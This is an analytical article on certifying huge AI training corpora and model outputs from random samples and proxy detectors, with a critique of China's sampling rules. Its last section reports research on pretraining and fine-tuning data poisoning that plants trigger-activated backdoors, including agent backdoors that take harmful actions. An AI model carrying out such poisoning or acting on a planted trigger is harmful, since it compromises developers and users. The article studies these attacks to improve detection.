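# Certifying large batches of AI training data or model outputs from sampled proxy measurements

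## What a sample can say about a batch

Sampling inspection means judging a large set of things by examining some of them. Factories adopted it widely during the Second World War to accept or reject lots of goods, and veterinary services use much the same arithmetic to declare a herd or a region free of a disease. AI developers train models on corpora that can hold billions of documents or images, and their deployed models produce billions of outputs. Nobody examines all of either set, so a developer, an online platform or a regulator inspects a random sample, or runs a quick detector, and then declares the whole set acceptable.

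Random sampling works well for common features and badly for rare ones. Four hundred documents are enough to estimate what share of a corpus is in French. The same sample gives almost no information about a kind of document that turns up once in a million, such as working instructions for a weapon, even though a corpus of a billion documents would contain a thousand of them.

A batch is the whole set of items that the inspector has to judge. An item can be a document, an image, a prompt with its response, or a complete run of an agent. Harmful items are any that the inspector wants to keep out, and prevalence is their share of the batch. A certificate is a claim, with a stated chance of error, that the prevalence or the number of harmful items is below a given limit.

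### Three claims that sound alike

A prevalence claim is that the share of harmful items in the batch is below a limit, such as 0.1%. A count claim is that the number of harmful items is below some number m. An absence claim is that the batch contains no harmful items, which is the count claim with m = 1.

How much a claim about prevalence differs from a claim about count or absence depends on the size of the batch. A prevalence of 0.1% means ten items in a batch of 10,000 and a million in a batch of a billion. When the harm is mild and grows with frequency, as with rude replies from a chatbot, a limit on prevalence may be enough. When a single item can do the damage, the person relying on the certificate needs a claim about count or absence, because even a very low limit on prevalence can still allow many harmful items in a large batch.

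Words like "disease-free" and "clean" hide the difference between having no defects and having few. In their work on sample sizes for animal-health surveys, Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) treat a population as "disease-free" when the prevalence of disease is below a chosen threshold. Veterinary epidemiologists know this convention, but someone who reads "clean dataset" in a model's documentation probably does not.

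### When the sample comes back clean

If a share p of the items in a batch is harmful, each random draw yields a harmless item with probability 1 − p, and n draws yield only harmless items with probability (1 − p)^n. This formula assumes that each item is put back before the next draw. Inspectors don't put items back, but the difference is negligible when the batch is far larger than the sample. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 100 contains no harmful items with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A batch of a billion items would hold ten million harmful ones at that prevalence, and more than a third of such inspections would find none of them.

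The bound comes from running this calculation backwards. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the prevalence at which a sample has a 5% chance of being clean. A clean sample is less likely at any higher prevalence, so an inspector who draws one can rule out those values at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is easy to work out mentally. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The limit itself, exact or approximate, is the zero-finding bound.

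Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In one of their examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* revisits, none of 167 patients had a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the reaction rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting zero deaths or complications that the risk may not be zero, and recommended the approximation for series of more than 30 patients.

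*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) includes a table of exact sample sizes. A limit of 5% requires 59 clean items, 1% requires 299, and 0.5% requires 598. Cutting the limit by a factor of ten multiplies the number of items needed by about ten.

Suppose an inspector draws 3,000 items from a training corpus and finds all of them clean. The upper bound on the share of harmful items is then 3/3,000, or 0.1% (the exact formula gives 0.0998%). The formula doesn't depend on the size of the batch, so 3,000 clean items support the same limit for a corpus of a million documents as for one of a billion. But the number of harmful documents that this limit allows grows with the corpus, from about a thousand in a million to about a million in a billion.

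Two misreadings of the bound are common. The 95% describes the method. If the prevalence is at or above the limit, a sample will come back clean at most one time in twenty. The first mistake is to read the 95% as the chance that this particular batch lies below the limit, which also depends on how likely a bad batch was before sampling. The second is to treat the bound as an estimate of the prevalence. If one team checks 3,000 items from its corpus, another checks 300 from a different corpus, and both find nothing, their bounds are 0.1% and 1%, but the tenfold gap reflects only the difference in sample size.

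*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, adopted out of caution, may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which expresses existing knowledge as a prior distribution and reports the full posterior distribution. That seems right for a developer making an internal decision. It is harder to apply when the developer has to convince a regulator, because the developer's prior confidence in its own data is likely to be what is in dispute. The zero-finding bound doesn't require them to agree on a prior.

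### Counting harmful items in a finite batch

A claim about the number of harmful items in a batch requires a formula that includes the batch size. Suppose a batch holds N items, m of them harmful, and an inspector draws n at random without replacement. The sample misses any given harmful item with probability 1 − n/N. It misses all m with probability of about (1 − n/N)^m, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the exact probability never exceeds this figure.

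For a sample of 3,000 from a billion documents, n/N is three in a million. If the corpus contains 1,000 harmful documents, the sample has a 99.7% chance of missing all of them. To reduce that chance to 5% when there are m harmful documents, the inspector needs n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)). For a batch of a billion, this gives the following sample sizes:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean items needed | Share of the batch |
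|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000,000 harmful items | about 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | about 300,000 | 0.03% |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 2.99 million | 0.3% |
| Fewer than 100 | 29.5 million | 3% |
| Fewer than 10 | 259 million | 26% |
| None | 950 million | 95% |

In the last row, the batch contains a single harmful item, and the sample misses it with probability exactly 1 − n/N. To reduce that probability to 5%, the inspector would have to read 95% of the batch, so it would be simpler to read all of it.

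Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a better search method, such as choosing each item based on those already read, can reduce the number of inspections only slightly. Their theorem covers the items left after filtering, which are the whole batch of N items if there is no filter. Let δ be the probability of certifying a batch that has m or more harmful items, and β the probability of failing to certify a batch that has none. Then any valid procedure, adaptive or not, must inspect at least (1 − β − δ) × N/m items on average when the batch has no harmful items. With m = 1, δ = 5% and β = 1%, that is 94% of the batch.

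The proof starts with a clean batch and supposes that m items, chosen at random, are harmful instead. Unless the inspector opens one of those items, the inspection runs exactly as before and ends in the same certificate. A guarantee that must hold wherever the harmful items lie therefore requires the inspector to read enough items to be likely to open a harmful one.

### Replacing the careful reader with a proxy

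A program can scan 950 million documents, which is far more than an expert could read. A proxy is a quick measurement used in place of careful judgement, such as a keyword match, a comparison of each file's hash (its digital fingerprint) with those of known files, a classifier's score, or another model's output. The careful judgement, usually an expert's, is called the reference label. Comparing the proxy with the reference label sorts a batch into four groups. Here is an invented batch of a million items with a prevalence of 0.1%.

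| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the proxy | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the proxy flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the proxy flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Each of these rates has a column total as its denominator, and people make mistakes when they divide by a row total or the whole batch instead. For example, only 7.4% of the flagged items are harmful, even though the false positive rate is 1%.

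The 200 missed items are all in the unflagged pool, so an auditor has to look for them there. They make up only 0.02% of the batch but a fifth of all the harm in it. In a starker case from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of a corpus is relevant and an audit shows that the filter missed at most 0.5% of the corpus, which guarantees a sensitivity of only 50%.

Suppose an inspector draws n items at random, runs the proxy on each and passes every flagged item to an expert, who finds none of them harmful. If p is the share of harmful items in the batch and s is the proxy's sensitivity, the chance that it flags a harmful item, then a random item is both harmful and flagged with probability sp. The probability of finding no harmful items is therefore (1 − sp)^n, and the upper bound on p after such a result rises from about 3/n to about 3/(ns). Veterinary surveys use the same expression because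 laboratory tests also miss infected animals. *Important formulae for surveillance*, a reference sheet from the animal-health consultancy AusVet, gives the chance of detecting an infected group as 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

A proxy with sensitivity s in effect shrinks a sample of n items to ns. With 3,000 items, a sensitivity of 80% raises the limit on prevalence from 0.1% to 0.125%, and a sensitivity of 10% raises it to 1%. At 80% sensitivity, a sample of 3,750 items would bring the limit back to 0.1%. Because a proxy takes few resources to run, a larger sample can often make up for a mediocre detector.

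The expert's check on the flagged items matters a great deal here. At a false positive rate of 1%, a sample of 3,000 harmless items produces about 30 flags, so without a check no sample would ever count as clean. But the checker also makes mistakes. If experts recognise 90% of the truly harmful items that reach them, the sensitivity of the two steps together is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the limit moves to 0.14%. The animal-health service of the US Department of Agriculture, USDA APHIS, makes this point about its own testing: rounds of confirmation that remove nearly all false positives also lower sensitivity, so the sample-size equation has to use the sensitivity of the whole protocol. (Where nobody can check the flags, the raw flagged share needs a correction for false positives instead.)

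The limit now depends on s, which has to be measured, and the measurement may not carry over to a new batch. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful documents in English and 10% of those in other languages. On a test set whose harmful documents are nine-tenths English, its sensitivity is 82%. In a corpus with the opposite mix, it is 18%, so the limit after 3,000 items is 0.56%, not the 0.12% that the test result would suggest. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this problem by dividing by a floor, a sensitivity that the proxy is known to reach on every kind of harmful item. This is safe, but it gives no bound if the proxy never flags some kind of harm, because the floor is then zero.

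Running a proxy over the entire batch does not solve the 95% problem on its own, because the proxy can miss harmful items. If a proxy with sensitivity s checks a sample of n items from a batch of N, the chance that all m harmful items go undetected is about (1 − sn/N)^m, provided that the proxy's misses are independent. (AusVet's online calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom*, handles a finite population and a test of known sensitivity without false positives.) For a complete scan, n equals N and the chance is (1 − s)^m, so a detector with 80% sensitivity still misses a lone harmful item one time in five. An absence claim at 95% confidence therefore requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, even with a complete scan. Hash matching can meet that standard, but the resulting claim covers only exact copies of files already on the hash list.

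### What the formulas take for granted

Every formula so far assumes random selection, meaning that each item in the batch has the same chance of entering the sample. The first 3,000 documents in a corpus sorted by source are not a random sample. The problem is subtler with model outputs, because testers often write the prompts themselves. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-finding bound to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs, and gets the same figure of 299 clean trials for a harm rate of 1%. Kaur treats similarity between test prompts and real use as a separate requirement, which adding more prompts that don't resemble real use does not help to meet.

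The inspector must also set the acceptance rule before seeing any labels. Suppose the prevalence is 0.1% and the team draws 3,000 items, finds a harmful one, puts it down to bad luck and draws again. Each sample has a 5% chance of containing no harmful items, so a team that allows itself five attempts and reports the clean one will pass this batch 23% of the time. Repairing the filter after finding a harmful item is sensible, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the team cannot then certify the result with the labels that guided the repair. It needs a fresh sample, or a procedure for repeated looks with an error rate worked out beforehand. An acceptance rule can permit a stated number of bad items, as China's sampling rules for AI training data do, but the resulting limit is weaker. One harmful item in 3,000 puts the 95% upper limit on prevalence at about 0.16%.

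The third assumption, independence, fails when the inspector samples related items in groups. It is often easier to pick some websites and read twenty pages from each, or to pick some prompts and collect twenty responses to each, than to draw items individually from the full list. But pages from one site tend to be harmful or harmless together, so after a few clean pages the next one adds little information. In the extreme case of near-duplicates, twenty copies of one document amount to a single observation. Clustering in the batch does not break independence if the inspector draws items one at a time at random from the full list, since each draw still has the same chance p of being harmful.

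Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items from each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. ρ is 0 when those items are no more alike than any other pair and 1 when they always share a label. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If a sample has 3,000 pages, twenty from each of 150 websites, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 and the effective sample size is 625. The upper limit on prevalence when no harmful pages are found then rises from 0.1% to about 0.48%. In a billion pages, that allows for about 4.8 million harmful ones instead of one million. The correction is approximate, because the design effect describes the spread of an average while the limit depends on the chance that a sample contains no harmful pages, but it gives the right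 order of magnitude.

Animal-health surveys are designed to account for clustering. Disease clusters by herd, so the software Kopacka describes in *FFD* for the Austrian food safety agency plans surveys that sample herds first and then animals within them. It also allows for imperfect tests. Proxies add another source of dependence. A classifier that misses one harmful document will probably miss its near-copies too, so (1 − s)^m understates the chance that it misses them all.

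A sample with no harmful items contains no information about how harmful items cluster, so the value of ρ has to come from earlier batches or from a guess. An inspector with neither can assume ρ = 1 and count clusters instead of pages. The 150 websites then give a limit of 3/150, or 2%.

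## China's sampling rules for training data and model outputs

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains an acceptance plan, a rule that fixes in advance the sample size and the number of bad items above which a batch fails. An assessor reads 4,000 training items, and the data pass if at least 96% of them contain none of the listed risks. The standard, cited here as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, worked from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued that document as TC260-003 in February 2024, with the same sample size and pass rate.

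The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the standard doesn't bind developers as a statute does. It matters because of the filing system, under which developers register with the authorities services that can shape public opinion. TC260 told developers to run its sampling tests when they filed and to submit a report signed by at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative. If a test failed, the developer had to explain the failure, and the overall verdict dropped from "fully met" to "partially met".

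The 2025 standard puts the 4,000-item sample and the 96% pass rate in an appendix labeled "for reference", and the limits for data sources and model outputs in the main text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in a note to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

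### What counts as a bad item

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", and several of these are political: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism, and harming the national image. The same group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine more are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial (such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets), and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice and don't count for data sources.

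A pass rate under this list therefore cannot be compared with a harm rate from a developer elsewhere, who would not count criticism of the Chinese state as harm. The list also has no weights, so a pirated short story and a terrorist manual each count as one bad item. TC260 had separately urged developers to watch for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such passage, and its list has no separate entry for weapons, though instructions for making them would presumably fall under "other content prohibited by laws".

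### The tests and their pass marks

These are the main sampling tests in the 2025 text:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items per mode (text, images, audio, video) | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the items in each mode | 98% free of listed risks |
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of unstated size | No more than 5% bad |
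| Model outputs, by hand | Answers to 1,000 test questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Model outputs, by keywords and classifiers | Answers to 1,000 test questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Sampling each mode separately is new. In 2024 the 4,000 items came from the corpus as a whole, so if images made up 5% of it, the assessor would have seen about 200 images. The standard still doesn't define an item, and the choice of definition can change the verdict. Suppose every document has ten paragraphs, and 5% of documents contain one bad paragraph each. The corpus is 5% bad if an item is a document, but 0.5% bad if an item is a paragraph.

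The keyword and classifier check would sample 100 million documents from a corpus of a billion. Sampling error is negligible at that size, so the result depends on the proxy. Developers must have at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers that cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no minimum sensitivity, and a weaker detector makes the test easier to pass. For example, a detector that catches half of the bad items and raises no false alarms would flag 2% of a corpus that is 4% bad, and the corpus would pass. Developers must also filter all their training data before use, but the standard doesn't prohibit using the same classifier for the filtering and the check, in which case the filter would already have removed whatever the check could flag.

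The output tests draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. Because one pass mark covers the whole bank, a model can pass while failing completely on one subject. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a model that answers all 50 badly and the rest well has a failure rate of 2.5%, well below the permitted 10%. It could fail completely on three subjects of that size and still pass almost every time.

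The refusal test has the same weakness. The smallest permitted bank has 500 questions that the model should refuse, and as few as 20 of them may cover a given risk. A model that answers all 20 and refuses the other 480 would answer about 12 of the 300 sampled questions, which is under the limit of 15, and would pass about 95% of the time. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, although 20 questions are too few to estimate a failure rate with any precision.

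### How the 96% rule behaves

*How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards institute NIST's statistics handbook, defines a single sampling plan by its sample size n and acceptance number c. The batch fails if the sample contains more than c bad items. For China's hand check, n is 4,000 and c is 160 (4% of 4,000).

An operating characteristic curve gives the probability that a batch passes for each possible share of bad items. If that share is p and the batch is much larger than the sample, the probability of a pass is the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Each term is the chance of finding exactly k bad items, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With China's figures, the curve runs through these points:

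| Bad items in the corpus | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | more than 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

Such a curve shows engineers the producer's risk, which is the chance that the plan rejects a good batch, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance that it accepts a bad one. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, suggests a producer's risk of about 5% and a consumer's risk of 10% or less. Under the Chinese plan, the producer's risk is 5% when about 3.5% of items are bad, and the consumer's risk is 10% when about 4.4% are bad. These two rates are close together by industrial standards, so the plan distinguishes sharply between good and bad batches.

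The two risks can be calculated only after someone defines "good" and "bad". Truett recommends two separate thresholds, a quality level that should pass and a worse one that should fail. If the same number is used for both thresholds, the two risks add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. China's rule has only one threshold, 4%. A corpus exactly at 4% passes 52% of the time, and a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to aim for 3.5% or less.

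A corpus can pass and still contain many bad items. If the assessor finds exactly 160 bad items in the sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad items in the corpus is about 4.6%, or about 46 million items in a billion.

The plan has almost no effect on rare harms. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains instructions for a weapon, or 100,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. The sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. If one does turn up, it counts as only one of the 160 bad items the sample is allowed to contain. Removing all 100,000 from the corpus would raise the chance of passing by at most about 1.3 percentage points, and only if the corpus was already close to the 4% limit. Even if the sample contained no bad items of any kind, the corpus could still contain about 750,000 under the zero-finding bound.

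The standard separately requires developers to regularly inspect the model itself for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a few hundred poisoned documents can introduce. This seems right, since a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents.

### The allowance matters more than the sample size

A sample of 4,000 readings can support a much stricter rule without extra work for the assessor. With c = 7 instead of 160, a corpus with 0.1% bad items would pass about 95% of the time, and one with 0.3% would pass only about 9% of the time.

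A limit of 0.3% for all 31 risks together is probably unrealistic. The risks include copyright infringement and invasions of privacy, which are so common on the web that hardly any corpus would pass. The assessor could instead sort the same 4,000 readings by risk and apply a generous limit to copyright and a strict one to terrorism. If one item in 500 were harmful, the sample would be expected to contain eight such items, but harm at one in 10,000 would still be too rare for a sample of this size to detect reliably.

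The standard already has a strict allowance for personal information. The assessor draws 4,000 items from all the training data, and every sampled item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. The acceptance number, c, is zero, so a single violation fails the corpus. If 0.1% of items violate the rule, the corpus passes only 1.8% of the time. But the producer's risk is high. A corpus with one violation in 10,000 items fails a third of the time, and its developer may reasonably attribute the failure to chance.

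The rule for annotated data is even stricter. Developers must manually check a sample from each batch of data labelled to teach the model particular tasks, and a single item with illegal or unhealthy content invalidates the batch. The standard doesn't set a sample size for this check, so a developer who checks ten items per batch will rarely have to discard a batch.

### What the rule does well

At a minute per text, one person can check 4,000 texts by hand in only about 67 hours. The check is also easy to audit, because the sample size and pass mark are explicit numbers and an outside assessor can draw a new sample and compare the results. Many developers elsewhere publish no comparable figure for their training data. A rule that reliably stops a corpus with 5% bad items is better than a developer's assurance that it filtered the data carefully.

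The 5% limit on each source probably does more good than the check on the whole corpus, because bad material tends to cluster. If a fifth of a website's pages are pornographic, a sample of only 100 pages will almost always exceed the limit. Developers have to check each source before they collect from it and again afterwards, and an assessor then reviews at least 10% of the records.

The source check has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't specify a sample size. If 10% of a site's pages are bad, a developer who reads 20 of them has a 39% chance of finding no more than one, and the site then passes because one in 20 is exactly 5%. Second, a source can be a domain name, a data provider or an entire open-source dataset. A dataset with pages from a million websites can therefore meet the limit as a single source even if some of those websites contain only illegal material.

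### Plans that need fewer readings

A regulator who starts from two thresholds can calculate the sample size instead of choosing a round number. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies acceptance plans to the labels people attach to training data. The search starts with c, the maximum number of errors allowed in an accepted sample, set to 0. It finds the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk within its limit and the smallest that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. If the smallest is no larger than the largest, the plan uses the smallest. Otherwise, c goes up by one and the search repeats.

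A sample of about 830 items, with up to 33 bad ones allowed, is enough to pass a corpus with 3% bad items at least 95% of the time and fail one with 5% at least 90% of the time. China's plan samples nearly five times as many items, which lets it distinguish 3.5% from 4.4%. It is doubtful that anyone needs that distinction, given how much the verdict depends on the definition of an item.

An assessor can read even fewer items by not fixing the sample size in advance. In sequential sampling, the assessor reads items one at a time and compares the running count of bad ones with two boundaries. The assessor accepts the batch if the count crosses the lower boundary, rejects it if the count crosses the upper one, and otherwise reads another item. Klie and colleagues add a cut-off so that the process cannot continue indefinitely.

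They report that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer labels than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, for the same statistical guarantees. Because of that baseline, the figure does not mean that China could halve its 4,000 readings. Their simulations on two existing datasets better indicate how many labels a sequential plan saves over a fixed-sample plan. The stricter of their two settings treats an error rate of 1% as good and 3% as bad. On a dataset of names in news text, with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, the fixed plan needed 585 labels and the sequential plan with a cut-off needed about 92 on average. On a set of film reviews with 2% errors, the figures were 682 and about 462. The saving was smaller because 2% lies between the two thresholds, where the count takes longer to reach a boundary.

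Neither Chinese text prohibits a developer from drawing new samples until one passes. With five attempts, a corpus with 4.5% bad items would have about a 29% chance of passing, up from 7% with one attempt.

*SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for certifying datasets of computer code that addresses this. A public random seed fixes the order in which auditors check items, so the dataset's sponsor cannot choose a favorable sample. The results go into a running record with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with, say, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true share of bad items. Auditors can therefore look at the results after every item and stop whenever they like, whereas an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for one look at a sample size fixed beforehand.

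The extra freedom requires wider intervals. If a is the share of bad items among the first t, the upper limit is the smallest u above a for which

t × [a ln(a/u) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − u))] ≥ ln(2 log₂(2t)/δ).

The expression in square brackets measures how poorly a true share of u would fit the observed share a, and δ is the permitted chance of error. The right-hand side grows slowly with t to allow for repeated checks. The lower limit uses the same expression in the other direction. A dataset counts as clean once the upper limit falls to the tolerance and as dirty once the lower limit rises to it. Until then, it is pending.

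With a tolerance of 4% bad items, as in China's hand check, an audit would count a corpus as clean after about 360 readings if 1% of the sampled items were bad, and as dirty after about 170 if 10% were bad. At 3%, it would need about 4,400 readings, more than the Chinese plan uses. An audit of a corpus with exactly 4% bad items would probably never finish. This trade-off suits a regulator whose cases are mostly clear passes or clear failures.

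SIEVE is still a proposal without experiments, and its worked example contains an error. The example has 7 violations in 2,500 items. Mbodji and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.48% on the violation rate, which is below the 0.5% tolerance, so they classify the dataset as clean. Their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.83%, which would leave the dataset pending. Even an ordinary one-sided limit for a single look would be 0.53%, still above the tolerance.

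Stopping early also doesn't help with rare harms, which require many readings under any plan. After 4,000 items with no violations, SIEVE's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.16% on the violation rate, about twice the 0.075% from checking once at a sample size fixed in advance. In a corpus of a billion items, the higher limit allows about 1.6 million bad ones.

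## 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

A limit that allows a million bad documents is useless if a few hundred of them can change how a model behaves. Data poisoning means planting documents for that purpose. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, is vulnerable because much of its text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, at least for one simple effect, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training corpora grow. Researchers used to describe an attacker's strength as a share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would mean planting 200,000 documents in a corpus of 200 million. Because larger models train on more text, this implied that poisoning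 becomes harder as models grow.

### The experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was usually trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, which would make a model write gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

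They then compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor at any size.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% for the smallest, about 22 times as much. Even so, the backdoor was no weaker in the largest model.

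The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later, shorter training stage that uses selected examples. When the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. The curve they fitted to one set of results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo implies that a hundredfold increase in data requires about a sixth more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

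### How far the result extends

The poisoning made models produce gibberish, which is a crude effect, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

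Later work suggests that the number needed depends heavily on the effect. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned agents to take a harmful action on a trigger. They found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the training data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, after fine-tuning with only ten poisoned examples, which were 1% of the training set. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. An inspector therefore can't treat 250 as a general safety threshold.

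A planted behaviour also has to survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of small agents and kept all later training clean. In their strongest setup, a model with 600 million parameters took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of triggered prompts, and a model with 4 billion did so on 93%. But these runs poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a weaker setup, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the action on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The corpus was the same size throughout, so these runs can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

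Other results are more reassuring. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million retained less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, though for different effects and models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor from the preceding fine-tuning stage.

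Souly and colleagues also used a short round of corrective training to nearly eliminate a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. However, their corrective examples directly targeted the switch to German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't write such targeted examples, so it would be unwise to certify a corpus on the assumption that later training will remove any backdoors.

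### Harm by count and harm by rate

Doubling a corpus by adding clean documents halves the prevalence of harmful items. This improves the model if the harm depends on their share of the corpus, but if the harm depends on their number, the model is as compromised as before despite the lower prevalence.

Some damage from poisoning does depend on the share of tokens that are poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the tokens were corrupted, and measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. The difference was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and C and a are fitted constants. Certifying a limit on that share is a sensible way to guard against this kind of harm, but C and a vary with model size and training time, so a limit that suits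 one model may be too loose for another.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user with a certain name asked for a bird and received an archaic bird name. Afterwards, about 8% of the model's answers to general questions that mentioned this user name sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with other user names and modern bird names, the figure rose to 72%, apparently because the model learned from the contrast to connect the old-fashioned style with the name. The effect still depended on having enough archaic examples. In a second model, the full 600 produced a rate of 77%, but 100 of them in a training set of the same total size produced only 8%.

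In a corpus of 200 million documents, a prevalence limit of 0.1% allows 200,000 poisoned documents, 800 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. To keep the count below 250, the limit would have to be below 0.000125%, and it would have to fall further as the corpus grew.

### How much an inspector would have to read

By the finite-batch formula, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 documents requires a sample of 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%, of the corpus. That percentage is the same for any large corpus, so the number of documents to read grows in proportion:

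| Documents in the corpus | Share made up by 250 | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | 12,000 |
| 200 million | 0.000125% | 2.4 million |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 12 million |
| 10 billion | 0.0000025% | 119 million |

The second row roughly matches the scale of the largest model in the experiment, since 260 billion tokens make 200 million documents at an average of 1,300 tokens each. Reading 2.4 million documents at a minute each would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. China's hand check of 4,000 items would have a 0.5% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

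A clean sample of 2.4 million documents would support the claim that fewer than 250 poisoned documents remain. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so its threshold lies between the two, and a cautious inspector would want to rule out 100. That requires reading 5.9 million documents, about 3% of the corpus.

Readers must also recognise a poisoned document when they see one. If they recognise only one in ten, the required sample rises to about 12% of the corpus, or 24 million documents. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues got their strongest results from documents that resembled ordinary prose.

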